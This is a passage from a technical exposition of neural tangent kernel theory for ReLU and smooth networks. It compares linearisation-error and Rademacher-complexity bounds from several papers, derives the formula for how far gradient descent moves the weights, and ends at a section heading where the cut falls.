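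Holzmüller and Schölpple classify activations by the first derivative that jumps at zero, which determines how smooth the functions in the kernel's space must be. For ReLU with a bias and inputs on the unit sphere in d dimensions, the space consists of the functions whose derivatives up to order d/2 are square-integrable. That order is 1,536 for a CIFAR-10 image, so even the functions in the ReLU space must be very smooth in high dimensions. ELU, whose standard form first jumps in the second derivative, requires one order more. For tanh or GELU, all functions in the space have square-integrable derivatives of every order. With a bias, these spaces still contain all polynomials and can therefore approximate any continuous function, but approximating a rough function more closely requires ever larger norms. Smooth activations also make the linearisation error easier to control. The framework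 does not cover activations that themselves jump, such as a step function, because their tangent kernel is not well defined.

### ReLU with a large bias

One can make the derivative zero for most neurons by starting each bias at a large negative value. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks with Sparse Activation Induced by Large Bias*, study the network (1/√m) Σ_r a_r σ(w_r·x − b_r), in which every threshold b_r starts at the same number b and trains along with the weights. Its kernel, which they call the bias-generalised NTK, is

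(x·x′ + 1) P(w·x ≥ b and w·x′ ≥ b).

Setting b = 0 and freezing the thresholds gives the ordinary ReLU kernel. For an input of length 1, the fraction of active neurons is p = P(z ≥ b), which shrinks at least as fast as e^{−b²/2} and is 2.3 per cent at b = 2. Yang and colleagues prove that the number of active neurons stays of order m·e^{−b²/2} throughout training, so each step needs to update only a small part of the network. The chance that a small change in the weights switches a neuron on or off falls by the same factor.

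A higher threshold also makes the kernel more local. Of the neurons that are on for x, 83 per cent are also on for an input 30° away when b = 0, but only about 53 per cent when b = 2. Nearby inputs then share fewer features, so functions in the class can vary more independently between them, and less of what is learned at one input carries over to the other.

For a fixed distance B the complexity bound is B√(2p/n), which at b = 2 is 30 per cent of its value for the ordinary ReLU kernel. But this saving tends to disappear because fitting the labels requires a larger B at higher thresholds. For example, take n mutually orthogonal inputs, half labelled +1 and half −1. Fitting the labels exactly requires B to be about √(n/(2p)), so the complexity bound is about 1 at every threshold. Yang and colleagues prove a general bound on the complexity of √(8e^{−b²/2} yᵀH(b)⁻¹y/n) plus a smaller term, where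 y is the vector of labels and H(b) is the kernel matrix. Under their conditions the smallest eigenvalue of H(b) also shrinks like e^{−b²/2}, so in the worst case the two factors cancel. They conclude only that sparsity does not hurt generalisation.

Their experiment was consistent with this. A six-layer fully connected network with 1,024 neurons per layer reached 97.9, 97.7 and 97.3 per cent accuracy on MNIST with initial thresholds of 0, 0.5 and 1. The share of active neurons changed during training by no more than 2.5 per cent for the two lower thresholds and no more than 10 per cent for the highest. They had to normalise the signal after each layer, because with few active neurons it otherwise shrank from layer to layer until the network could not train.

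### Layer gradients in deep networks

In a deep network, the features of each layer are multiplied by the derivatives of all later layers. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) writes this out for L hidden layers of width m. The initial weights are standard normal, the output signs a are fixed, and a factor √(2/m) multiplies every activation. With one hidden layer, this network is √2 times f_W.

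Let h_l be the output of layer l, with h_0 = x, and let D_l be the diagonal matrix whose entries are the activation derivatives in layer l, 1 for neurons that are on and 0 for the others. Since σ(z) = σ′(z)z for ReLU, h_l = √(2/m) D_l W_l h_{l−1}, and the whole network is a product of matrices:

f_W(x) = aᵀ (√(2/m) D_L W_L) ⋯ (√(2/m) D_1 W_1) x.

Small weight changes do not alter the matrices D_l, except at inputs exactly on a neuron's boundary, so we can differentiate with respect to W_l as if they were constant. The gradient is

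∂f/∂W_l = g_l h_{l−1}ᵀ, where g_l = √(2/m) D_l W_{l+1}ᵀ √(2/m) D_{l+1} ⋯ W_Lᵀ √(2/m) D_L a.

The feature block of one neuron is again its input vector, now h_{l−1}, times a single number. That number is zero if the neuron is off. Otherwise it sums the contributions of the paths from the neuron to the output that pass only through neurons that are on. The norm of the gradient is ‖g_l‖ ‖h_{l−1}‖, so bounding the features requires bounding the matrix products in both factors.

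Multiplying the norms of the factors gives a poor bound. The matrix D_l has norm at most 1, and an m × m matrix of standard normal entries has norm close to 2√m, so each layer contributes a factor of up to √(2/m) × 2√m ≈ 2.8. For ten layers the product is about 33,000. Li and colleagues report that earlier analyses that bounded the network layer by layer this way got bounds of the form C^L for a constant C > 1.

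The norm of a matrix describes its effect on the worst possible vector, but with random matrices, the vector leaving one layer is almost never the worst one for the next. Take any fixed vector v and a neuron with random weights w that is on when w·h is positive. The weights w and −w are equally likely, exactly one of them switches the neuron on, and (w·v)² is the same for both. The average of σ′(w·h)(w·v)² is therefore half the average of (w·v)², or ‖v‖²/2. Summing over m neurons and multiplying by 2/m gives ‖v‖², so a layer preserves the squared length of v on average. Without the zeros in D_l, the squared length would double at every layer.

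Random fluctuations still accumulate, but they stay small when the layers are wide. If the width is at least of order L² log(nL/δ), then with probability 1 − δ every hidden output h_l has length between 0.82 and 1.15 on all n inputs. To bound the product on all vectors, Li and colleagues first bound it by a constant on vectors with at most about m/(L² log m) nonzero entries, where a union bound works. They then split an arbitrary vector into about L² log m such pieces. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the product's norm is at most of order L√(log m), so it grows about linearly with depth instead of exponentially.

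The symmetric initialisation in their paper is an exception. The last hidden layer consists of pairs of neurons with equal weights and opposite output signs, so f_{W(0)} is zero. Each pair's contributions to g_l cancel for every layer below the last, so the gradient features of those layers are exactly zero at initialisation. The linearised class therefore has features from the last hidden layer only, however deep the network is, although the lower layers receive gradients as soon as training breaks the symmetry.

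When every layer has independent initial weights, all layers contribute to the kernel. In the infinite-width limit, layer l adds h_{l−1}·h′_{l−1} multiplied by 1 − θ_j/π for each j from l − 1 to L − 1. Here h_{l−1} and h′_{l−1} are the inputs to layer l for x and x′, and θ_j is the angle between the outputs of layer j for x and x′. Each factor 1 − θ_j/π is the ReLU probability from the two-layer kernel, doubled by the scaling. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020) uses the same kernel in recursive form. For identical inputs, every factor is 1 and K(x, x) = L, so the complexity bound is B√(L/n).

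Depth also removes the restriction to linear and even functions. The experiments in *Frequency Bias* suggested that deep ReLU networks are universal even without biases, and Holzmüller and Schölpple prove it for every ReLU network with at least two hidden layers. They also prove that the kernel has the same function space at all these depths as it does for two-layer networks with a bias. Further layers change the norm of each function by at most a constant factor.

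## From the linearised class to the real network

The bound B/√(2n) limits the complexity of linearised networks, but gradient descent produces a real network f_W. Let e_W(x) be the linearisation error, the difference between f_W(x) and the linearised network with the same weights. Let G be the class of real networks with ‖W − W(0)‖_F ≤ B in which no single neuron has moved further than R. As in Cao and Gu's bound for deep networks, the linearisation error adds to the complexity of the linearised class:

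R_S(G) ≤ R_S(F_B) + (1/n) Σ_i sup over W in G of |e_W(x_i)|.

Unlike the complexity of F_B, the error term does not fall with more data.

All the methods below use the same example, with n = 10,000 data points, a total movement of at most B = 2, and a largest single-neuron movement of R = 4/√m, which is 0.04 for 10,000 neurons and 0.004 for a million. This R is twice the distance each neuron would move if they shared a total movement of 2 evenly. The linearised ReLU class has complexity at most 2/√20,000 = 0.014.

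### Smooth activations

For a smooth activation function, the error comes from the second derivatives of f_W with respect to the weights. These form the Hessian, a matrix with md rows and md columns. Each neuron's weights appear only in that neuron's own term of the sum, so the Hessian consists of one d × d block per neuron,

(a_r/√m) σ″(w_r·x) x xᵀ,

and zeros elsewhere. For an input of length 1, the only nonzero eigenvalue of this block is ±σ″(w_r·x)/√m. If |σ″| never exceeds β, the whole Hessian has norm at most β/√m, while the gradient keeps a length of about 0.7 at any width. Liu, Zhu and Belkin established the 1/√m scaling in 2020, and later stability analyses of smooth networks build on it, as Li and colleagues recount.

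By Taylor's theorem, the linearisation error is half of VᵀMV, where V is the weight change and M is the Hessian at some point between W(0) and W. This gives the earlier bound of βB²/(2√m). For GELU, with β = 0.80, the bound is 0.016 at 10,000 neurons and 0.0016 at a million. Adding the complexity of the linearised GELU class gives totals of 0.030 and 0.015.

The bound holds however unevenly the movement is divided among the neurons, so smooth activations need no limit R on how far each neuron moves. The gradient features also stay nearly constant, changing by at most βB/√m when the weights move a distance B. With 10,000 neurons, this maximum change is about 2 per cent of the features' length.

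### Counting the ReLU neurons that can switch

A ReLU neuron contributes no error unless it switches on or off. If |w_r(0)·x| > R, a movement of at most R cannot change the sign of w_r·x, and

σ(w_r·x) − σ(w_r(0)·x) = σ′(w_r(0)·x) (w_r − w_r(0))·x

holds exactly. Only a neuron with |w_r(0)·x| ≤ R can switch. If it does, the linearised network still treats it as on or off according to its initial state, and the error is |w_r·x|/√m. Since w_r·x has crossed zero while changing by at most R, this is at most R/√m.

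Few neurons can switch when the initial weights are Gaussian. For an input x of length 1, w_r(0)·x is a standard normal variable, whose density is at most 0.399, so it lies within R of zero with probability at most 0.8R. For R = 0.04 this is 3.19 per cent, or about 319 of 10,000 neurons, with a standard deviation of about 18 between random draws. If all of them switched with the largest possible error, the total error would be 319 × 0.04/100, or 0.13. With a million neurons and R = 0.004, about ten times as many neurons can switch, but each can contribute only a hundredth as much, so the total is 0.013. For m neurons, the estimate is 0.8R²√m.

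The true maximum at one input is about a quarter of this. A neuron that starts at a distance z from its switching point can end at most R − z beyond it, which halves the average error. The errors of neurons with a_r = +1 and a_r = −1 also have opposite signs, so the worst movement switches only one of the two groups, which halves the total again.

Even so, with the simple estimate, the error term falls to the linearised complexity, 0.014, only at about 815,000 neurons. Doubling the number of examples while keeping R√m and B fixed doubles the width required, because the complexity shrinks and the error term doesn't shrink with it.

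The features of a ReLU network are less stable than its output. Each switched neuron changes its whole feature block, so the squared length of the change in the feature vector equals 1/m times the number of switched neurons. In the example, the change can be as long as 0.18 at 10,000 neurons, about a quarter of the length of the feature vector. The output error remains smaller because a neuron can switch only where its own output is close to zero.

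For ReLU, the limit on how far each neuron can move is essential. Suppose that only the total movement is limited, to B = 2. Of the 5,000 neurons with a_r = +1, about 250 start within 0.063 of their switching point for a given input x. Moving each of them by 0.126 along x, in the direction that switches it, uses all the allowed movement, since 0.126 × √250 is about 2. On average these neurons end 0.095 beyond the switching point, giving a total error of 250 × 0.095/100, or 0.24. With a million neurons, the same construction still gives an error of 0.11. When only the total movement is limited, the worst error grows like B^{4/3}/m^{1/6}, so using a hundred times as many neurons only about halves it.

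### A complexity bound with both limits

Arora and colleagues turned the switching count into a bound on the complexity of G. They allow initial weights with standard deviation κ between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the initialisation, and for every B > 0 simultaneously,

R_S(G) ≤ (B/√(2n)) (1 + (2 log(2/δ)/m)^{1/4}) + 2R²√m/κ + R√(2 log(2/δ)).

Each term corresponds to one step of the proof, which replaces every neuron's output σ(w_r·x_i) with its linearised version and then bounds the resulting error.

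The B/√(2n) term is the trace bound for the linearised class. The trace of H is n times the average fraction of neurons that are on. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded variables can deviate from its mean, bounds this fraction by ½ + √(log(2/δ)/(2m)). The factor in brackets accounts for the excess over ½. For δ = 0.05, the factor is 1.16 at 10,000 neurons and 1.05 at a million.

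The R²√m term is the expected error from switching. For each pair of a neuron and an input within R of the switching point, Arora and colleagues allow an error of 2R, because they bound the change in the neuron's output and the change in its linearisation separately. As shown above, R would be enough. The constant on the R²√m term in their proof is 1.6, which they round up to 2.

The last term covers initialisations with more such pairs than expected. It again comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose here because it does not account for how rare the pairs are. At 10,000 neurons it allows for 136 extra neurons per input, whereas the typical fluctuation for one input is 18.

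In the example with κ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the three terms are 0.016, 0.32 and 0.11 at 10,000 neurons, totalling 0.45. At a million neurons they are 0.015, 0.032 and 0.011, totalling 0.058. At the smaller width, nearly all of the bound comes from the possibility of switching.

The scale κ is in the denominator because smaller initial weights lie closer to their switching points. Arora and colleagues need a small κ to keep the initial output near zero, and they used κ = 0.01 with 10,000 neurons in their experiments. If neurons in such a network could move by 0.04, four times the standard deviation of their starting values, 99.99 per cent of them could switch and the R²√m term would be 32. Their theorem avoids this by requiring a width of at least 1/κ² times a polynomial in n and other quantities.

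### Contraction one neuron at a time

Another method avoids linearisation altogether. Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang (2018) and Ji and Telgarsky (2019) applied Talagrand's contraction lemma to each neuron separately. Because the largest value of a sum is at most the sum of the largest values, the supremum splits over the neurons:

R_S(G) ≤ (1/(n√m)) Σ_r E_ε [ sup over w_r of Σ_i ε_i σ(w_r·x_i) ].

The sign a_r has disappeared because a_r ε_i has the same distribution as ε_i. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, so the contraction lemma allows us to replace σ(w_r·x_i) by w_r·x_i. The fixed initial part w_r(0)·x_i drops out. What remains is the correlation of Σ_i ε_i x_i with a movement of length at most R. The average length of that sum is at most √n, so each neuron contributes at most R√n, and

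R_S(G) ≤ R√m/√n.

With R = C/√m this is C/√n, which is how Lei and colleagues quote the result of Ji and Telgarsky. In the example C = 4, so the bound is 0.04 at every width. The bound has no error term and does not require Gaussian initial weights. It is larger than the linearised bound for a class that moves every neuron by R by only a factor of √2, because contraction treats every neuron as if it were on for every input.

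The bound ignores the limit B on total movement. Splitting the supremum gives each neuron the full radius R, as if all of them could move that far at once. R√m is at least as large as B, and much larger when the movement is uneven. If one neuron among 10,000 moves by 2 and the others don't move, B is 2 but R√m is 200, and the bound is 2.

### Splitting the pairs

The provable limits on B and R for gradient descent differ in this way. For the logistic loss, Lei and colleagues show that the weights stay within a total distance √C of a reference network W*, while each neuron moves at most C/√m from its initial value. C depends on how well W* fits the data and how far W* is from W(0). Contraction gives a complexity of C/√n for this class, while a linear model with the same total movement would give √C/√n. For C = 100 and 10,000 examples, these are 1 and 0.1, and a complexity of 1 makes the generalisation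 bound vacuous.

Lei and colleagues recover most of the difference by applying each argument only where it works well. A neuron and an input form a near pair if |w_r(0)·x_i| ≤ R, where R = C/√m, and a far pair otherwise. They subtract the initial network, write the correlation with the random signs as a sum over all pairs, and bound the near and far parts separately.

For far pairs, the change in a neuron's output is exactly linear in its weights, so their contributions add up to an inner product between the weight change and one vector built from the random signs, as in the linearised class. The average length of that vector is at most √n, so Cauchy–Schwarz bounds this part by √C/√n. This constant requires measuring the weight change from W*. In the published proof, it is measured from W(0), and a network in the class can be 2√C away from W(0). Shifting the centre to W* adds nothing to the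 bound, because it changes every member of the class by the same fixed function.

For near pairs Lei and colleagues use contraction. If neuron r has n_r near inputs, its contribution is at most (R/√m)√n_r, where plain contraction would have (R/√m)√n. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the sum over all neurons is at most R times the square root of the number of near pairs. If a fraction p of the pairs is near, this part of the complexity is at most

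(C/√n) √p.

This is the plain contraction bound multiplied by √p. In the example with 10,000 neurons, p is 0.032, and the near pairs add only 0.007.

Arora and colleagues count the same near pairs but take the absolute value of each error. The random signs then cannot cancel between examples, so the term for the near pairs, 2Rp√m, does not fall as n grows. For 10,000 neurons it is 0.26. Lei and colleagues keep the signs, so their term includes a factor of 1/√n.

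Their lemma, with R = C/√m, is

complexity ≤ C(√(2C) + log^{1/4}(n/δ)) / (√n m^{1/4}) + √C/√n.

Lei and colleagues use a more cautious count of near pairs than the Gaussian calculation above. Their count must hold for all n inputs at once, because the lemma covers every sample of size n drawn from the training inputs, repetitions included. They need this coverage to apply the theorem for smooth losses from which they derive their risk bounds. For 10,000 neurons and δ = 0.05, their count allows about 800 near neurons per input instead of 319. Part of the excess comes from a constant of 2/√π where the normal density gives 2/√(2π).

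The lemma improves on C/√n for two reasons. The far pairs contribute √C instead of C. The near pairs still contribute C, but multiplied by √p, which shrinks like √C/m^{1/4}. The near pairs therefore contribute less than the far pairs once m is of order C⁴, up to logarithms, and this threshold contains no power of n. By contrast, adding the largest linearisation error to the bound for F_B requires a width of about 1.3C³n. With C = 100, 10,000 examples and 100 million neurons, the lemma gives 0.26, while contraction gives 1.

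The example is the class of Lei and colleagues with C = 4 and W* = W(0), so all the bounds apply to it.

| Method | 10,000 neurons | 1,000,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Linearised ReLU class only | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| GELU network: linearised class plus Taylor remainder | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| ReLU network: linearised class plus expected switching error | 0.14 | 0.027 |
| ReLU network: lemma of Arora and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.058 |
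| ReLU network: contraction | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| ReLU network: lemma of Lei and colleagues | 0.039 | 0.026 |

For this small C and 10,000 neurons, contraction does as well as any other method and is the simplest. The lemma of Lei and colleagues is clearly better only when C is large and the network is wide enough for that C.

### Deep ReLU networks

In a deep network, the inputs to a neuron also change during training, because the layers below it move. The pairs of neurons and inputs that can switch no longer depend on the initial weights alone. Li and colleagues analyse networks with L hidden layers in the scaling described earlier, with a factor √(2/m) on every activation. Their R limits the movement of each layer's whole weight matrix, measured by the spectral norm, which is the most that the matrix can stretch a vector. It does not limit single neurons. Near initialisation they bound the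 linearisation error on every training input by a quantity of order

L^{8/3} R^{4/3} / m^{1/6},

times (log m)^{2/3}. The powers of R and m are the same as in the two-layer example where only the total movement had a limit, and they have the same cause.

The proof starts by counting the neurons in one layer that switch for a given input. For any threshold t, on the order of mt neurons start within t of their switching point, and all of these may switch. Any other neuron switches only if its input changes by more than t. The squares of these changes add up to at most order L⁴R² log m over the whole layer, so no more than about (L⁴R² log m)/t² such neurons can switch. The best threshold makes the two counts equal, which gives a total of order L^{4/3}(mR)^{2/3}, ignoring logarithms here and below.

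Dividing by m and taking the square root gives the change in the features of the last hidden layer, L^{2/3}R^{1/3}/m^{1/6}. In lower layers the features also pass through the weight matrices above them, which multiplies the change by L. Multiplying by the movement R and summing over the L layers gives the error bound, L × L^{5/3}R^{1/3}/m^{1/6} × R = L^{8/3}R^{4/3}/m^{1/6}.

The factor of L for the upper layers is harder to justify than at initialisation, because the matrices now contain switched neurons. Li and colleagues expand the product of matrices into a sum in which each term picks out the switched neurons in some of the layers. Since few neurons switch, a section of the product that begins and ends at switched neurons has norm of order 1/L. A term that picks out j layers is therefore of order (1/L)^{j−1}, and there are at most (eL/j)^j such terms. The sum stays of order L instead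 of growing exponentially with depth.

For the error to be no larger than 1/√n, the width must be of order L^{16}R⁸n³. The paper's risk theorem requires the same order, apart from logarithms and a factor of the input dimension d. For ten layers, R = 2 and 10,000 examples, L^{16}R⁸n³ is about 10³⁰ neurons per layer, before constants. The result therefore establishes how the bound scales for extremely wide networks but gives no usable number for a network of ordinary size.

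### Depth in the complexity bounds

Once the linearisation error is this small, the complexity follows from the argument for linear classes. Let F bound the squared distance from a reference network that does not depend on the sample. A network in the class is then at most 2√F from the initial weights. Li and colleagues show that the gradient features at initialisation have length at most √2, so the linear part has complexity at most 2√(2F/n), and the linearisation error adds order 1/√n. The total is of order √(F/n), with no explicit depth factor.

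Chen, Cao, Zou and Gu (2021) had a bound for the same kind of network. As Li and colleagues quote it, the complexity is, up to logarithms, at most the smaller of

4^L L √(mF/n) and L^{3/2}√(F/n) + L^{11/3}F^{2/3}/m^{1/6}.

The expression with 4^L grows with the width and exponentially with depth. For ten layers, the factor 4^L L is about ten million. The other expression is a linearisation bound. At very large width, its leading term is L^{3/2} times the bound of Li and colleagues, or 32 times for ten layers.

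Part of this improvement comes from the symmetric initialisation, which leaves only the gradient features of the last hidden layer. With independent initial weights in every layer, K(x, x) is about L and the bound would be of order √(LF/n), which is smaller than that of Chen and colleagues by a factor of L.

The near-and-far split of Lei and colleagues does not apply directly to deep networks, because a deep network's output is not a sum of separate terms, one for each trained neuron. Li and colleagues left open whether a similar complexity bound holds for deep networks whose width grows only as a power of log n.

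### Covering the input sphere

The risk theorem also requires a bound on the loss of every network in the class on every input, including inputs outside the training set. This depends on a bound on how far the hidden outputs h_l move from their initial values over the whole unit sphere. The layer-by-layer method of earlier proofs gives a bound of order C′^L R/√m, for a constant C′ > 1.

Li and colleagues first prove a better bound for a finite set of N inputs. They write the change in h_l as a sum over the layers below, where each term contains the movement of one layer and the product of the matrices above it. Each product has norm of order L/√m, so the change in h_l is of order L²R/√m, up to logarithms. The proof works if the width is at least of order L^{10}R² log N, again up to logarithms.

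The proof passes from N inputs to the whole sphere by covering the sphere with points so close together that every input lies within 1/(C′^L √m) of one of them. By the crude layer-by-layer bound, the network multiplies the distance between an input and its nearest covering point by at most C′^L. The exponential factors cancel, so the two outputs differ by at most 1/√m.

The cover can contain up to (1 + 2C′^L √m)^d points. For ten layers of 10,000 neurons and CIFAR-10 images, with C′ = 2.8, this is about 10^{20,800}. But the required width depends on this number only through its natural logarithm, which is about 48,000 and grows in proportion to d and L. The exponential dependence on depth therefore adds only one factor of L to the required width, for a total of L^{11}.

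The vector of ±1 output weights has length √m, so the network's output changes by at most order L²R anywhere on the sphere. For a class of squared radius F, the largest logistic loss is then at most twice that of the reference network plus a term of order L⁴F log m.

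## How far training moves the weights when fitting labels

The complexity bounds above depend on B, the distance of the weights from initialisation, but do not determine its size. For the squared loss, a short formula gives B in terms of the labels and the kernel matrix, so B can be computed before training.

### The distance for squared loss

Arora and colleagues derive the formula for the linearised network, assuming that its output starts at zero. Put the gradient features of the n examples side by side as the columns of a matrix Z, so that H = ZᵀZ. If v is the list of all weight changes, the outputs on the training inputs are u = Zᵀv, and one step of gradient descent is

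v ← v − ηZ(u − y), where y is the vector of labels.

Multiplying both sides by Zᵀ shows that each step multiplies the error u − y by the matrix I − ηH. The error starts at −y, so after k steps it is −(I − ηH)^k y. Adding up all the steps gives a geometric series,

v = ηZ Σ_k (I − ηH)^k y = ZH⁻¹y,

which converges if η is small enough and all eigenvalues of H are positive. The squared distance from initialisation is then

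‖v‖² = yᵀH⁻¹ZᵀZH⁻¹y = yᵀH⁻¹y.

The vector v is the shortest movement that fits the labels exactly. Any other exact fit differs from v by a vector orthogonal to every column of Z. Since v is a combination of those columns, adding such a vector makes it longer.

Let q_i be the eigenvectors of H, with length 1 and eigenvalues λ_i. Then

yᵀH⁻¹y = Σ_i (q_i·y)²/λ_i.

The weights need to move only a little to fit labels that line up with eigenvectors q_i whose eigenvalues λ_i are large. Gradient descent also fits these labels quickly, because each step multiplies the error along q_i by 1 − ηλ_i.

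Two optimisers can fit the labels at different speeds and still move the weights the same distance. Zhang, Martens and Grosse (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, study an optimiser whose step on this model is −ηZH⁻¹(u − y). The H⁻¹, which gradient descent lacks, makes every part of the error shrink by the same factor 1 − η at each step, so random labels take no longer to fit than true ones. Each step is still a combination of the columns of Z, so training ends at the same point as gradient descent, ZH⁻¹y. They prove a test bound with the same leading term as the one for gradient descent.

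### Two examples

Two inputs 30° apart have a kernel value of 0.361 with each other, and each has a value of 0.5 with itself. The kernel matrix therefore has eigenvalue 0.861 for the direction (1, 1) and 0.139 for (1, −1).

If both labels are +1, yᵀH⁻¹y = 2/0.861 = 2.32, and the weights move a distance of 1.52. If the labels are +1 and −1, yᵀH⁻¹y = 2/0.139 = 14.4, and the weights move 3.79. Gradient descent with a small learning rate also takes about six times as many steps to fit the opposite labels as to fit the equal ones.

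The features of the two inputs are √(2 × 0.139) = 0.53 apart, so the weights must move at least 2/0.53 = 3.79 to make the outputs differ by 2. For inputs one degree apart, the features are 0.076 apart, and the weights must move about 26 to fit opposite labels but only 1.42 to fit equal ones.

### The test bound

The complexity of the linearised class at radius B is at most B/√(2n), and the generalisation theorem doubles it. With B = √(yᵀH⁻¹y) and a training loss near zero, the bound on the population risk is

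√(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n),

plus a term of order √(log(n/(λ₀δ))/n), where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of H and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Arora and colleagues prove this for the real two-layer ReLU network, with H taken at infinite width. The loss must lie between 0 and 1, be 1-Lipschitz in the prediction and vanish when the prediction is correct. For labels ±1, the same expression bounds the classification error.

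The theorem has three conditions:

- With high probability over the sample, the smallest eigenvalue is at least some λ₀ > 0.
- The initial weights have a standard deviation κ of at most order λ₀δ/n.
- The width is at least 1/κ² times an unspecified polynomial in n, 1/λ₀ and 1/δ.

The proof shows that the real weights move in total by at most √(yᵀH⁻¹y), plus an error of order nκ/(λ₀δ) from the initial output and another that shrinks like m^{−1/4}. No single neuron moves by more than order n/(λ₀√(δm)). The complexity bound for real networks from the previous section uses both limits.

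The bound is vacuous once the squared distance yᵀH⁻¹y exceeds n/2. Adding an example never reduces this distance, because the weights must then fit one more label. More data tightens the bound only if the squared distance grows more slowly than n.

### Random labels on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Arora and colleagues tested the formula on two classes each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the eigenvalues of H fell quickly, and the true labels lined up mostly with the top eigenvectors, while random labels were spread almost evenly over all of them. The results on CIFAR-10 were similar. The researchers also built worst-case labels from the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. Gradient descent fitted the true labels fastest and was very slow on the worst-case ones, as the theory predicts.

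In a second experiment, they replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones and trained to convergence each time. The measure √(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n) rose with the share of random labels and nearly matched the trend of the test error, so it separates true labels from random ones.

The bound's trend as more labels are randomised is more informative than its value. For random ±1 labels, the average of yᵀH⁻¹y is the sum of 1/λ_i over all eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of H average ½, so this sum is at least 2n, which gives a bound of 2 on an error rate of about one half. If a share p of the labels is random, the average is at least (2p − p²) × 2n. The corresponding bound passes 1 at p = 0.134, when only about 7 per cent of the labels are wrong.

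### Functions with a bounded cost

If the labels come from a fixed function g, the distance the weights move can stay bounded as the number of examples grows. Suppose the linearised class of infinite width contains g at radius M. Then a movement of length M fits every sample exactly. Gradient descent finds the shortest such movement, so √(yᵀH⁻¹y) ≤ M, and the test bound becomes √2·M/√n.

The bound from Arora and colleagues for linear functions and even powers, M ≤ 3p|α|‖β‖^p for α(β·x)^p, extends to sums. The square root of yᵀH⁻¹y behaves like a length, so the cost of a sum of functions is at most the sum of their costs. This gives the following examples:

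- **Linear functions.** At the movement of 2 that suffices for ‖β‖ = 1, 800 examples bring the leading term of the test bound down to 0.1.
- **Quadratic functions xᵀAx.** The cost is at most 6 times the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of A.
- **Cosines, g(x) = cos(β·x) − 1.** The cost is at most 3‖β‖ sinh(‖β‖). This is 3.5 for ‖β‖ = 1 and about 1,100 for ‖β‖ = 5. At ‖β‖ = 5, a bound of 0.1 requires about 250 million examples.
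- **g(x) = z·arctan(z/2) with z = β·x and ‖β‖ ≤ 1.** The cost is at most 3.6. An earlier theorem by Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang does not cover this function, because it requires the power series to converge even after its terms are multiplied by rapidly growing factors.

The guarantee depends strongly on how smooth the target function is. For a cosine, the estimated distance the weights must move to fit the labels grows exponentially with the frequency, and the number of examples needed grows with the square of that estimate.

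### Competing with the best linearised network

Cao and Gu obtain a bound for deep ReLU networks without computing the distance or requiring an exact fit. They analyse stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which here takes one step per example and uses each example once. The loss is the logistic loss ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^{−z}), where z is the label times the output. Their result concerns a network picked at random from the n networks that occur during training. If the width is at least of order n⁷, times a polynomial in ρ and the depth L and logarithmic factors, then with probability at least 1 − δ the expected classification error of this network is at most

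min over f in the NTRF class of (4/n) Σ_i ℓ(y_i f(x_i)) + O(Lρ/√n + √(log(1/δ)/n)).

The trained network thus does nearly as well as the best linearised network of radius ρ/√m per layer, up to a factor of 4. This factor appears because 4ℓ is at least 1 whenever the prediction is wrong.

The proof uses an argument from online learning, where a learner sees examples one at a time and incurs a loss on each before updating.

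1. Near initialisation the network is almost linear in its weights, and the loss is convex in the output. The loss on example i is therefore almost convex in the weights: it lies above its tangent plane except for a small error ε.
2. Let W* be any weights in the class. By this near-convexity, the loss of the current weights exceeds the loss of W* by at most the drop in squared distance to W* during the step, divided by 2η, plus terms of order Lηm and ε.
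3. Summing over all n steps, the distances cancel except for the first and last. The average excess loss is at most Lρ²/(2ηmn) plus terms of order Lηm and ε. A learning rate of order ρ/(m√n) balances the first two terms at order Lρ/√n.
4. The weights used on example i depend only on the earlier examples, so their error on example i is an honest test. The average of these n test errors is close to the average population error, within √(2 log(1/δ)/n).

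The argument uses neither Rademacher complexity nor uniform convergence, yet its term Lρ/√n has the same order as the complexity of the NTRF class with separate limits for each layer. It also needs no lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue. However, the guarantee covers only a randomly chosen network from a single pass over the data, so it does not apply to a network trained for many passes until it fits every label.

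To compare with Arora and colleagues, Cao and Gu ask how large ρ must be to make the training loss negligible. Let Θ be the n × n matrix of inner products of the gradient features of all layers, divided by m, in the limit of infinite width. The bound then has order

L √(ỹᵀΘ⁻¹ỹ/n), up to logarithmic factors,

plus the same √(log(1/δ)/n). Here ỹ can be any vector of targets that have the same signs as the labels and size at least 1. The freedom in ỹ helps because a correct output larger than 1 need not come back down to exactly 1. Part of the logarithmic factor comes from the logistic loss, which never reaches zero. For 10,000 examples, the proof scales the targets by 4.6 plus the largest initial output to push each loss below 0.01. This version does require positive eigenvalues, and its width condition is an unspecified function of n, L, δ and the smallest eigenvalue.

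For two-layer networks, Θ equals H plus a positive semi-definite matrix from the output weights. Cao and Gu call their bound sharper because yᵀΘ⁻¹y is never larger than yᵀH⁻¹y. However, the extra features make the class richer. In the example of two inputs 30° apart with opposite labels, the squared distance falls from 14.4 to 7.7, but the trace of the kernel matrix triples. The trace bound depends on the distance times the square root of the trace, and this product rises by 27 per cent for opposite labels and falls by 3 per cent for equal labels.

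Cao and Gu evaluated both bounds for a five-layer network on the MNIST digits 3 and 8. They first approximated the smallest loss that the NTRF class can reach for networks with 200, 500 and 2,000 neurons per layer. The loss fell as the radius grew, and wider networks needed a smaller radius, as the scale ρ/√m predicts. They then flipped a growing share of the labels and plotted √(yᵀΘ⁻¹y/n), which rose steadily with that share. They conclude that this bound predicts a low test error when most labels are true and can exceed 1 when half are flipped.

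The plotted quantity leaves out the factor L and the logarithms. The diagonal entries of Θ are (L + 1)/2 = 3, so for random labels the average of yᵀΘ⁻¹y/n is at least 1/3, which corresponds to a plotted value of 0.58. Multiplying this by L = 5 gives 2.9. The plots support using the measure to gauge label noise, but they do not give a numerical guarantee on the error.

### The smallest eigenvalue

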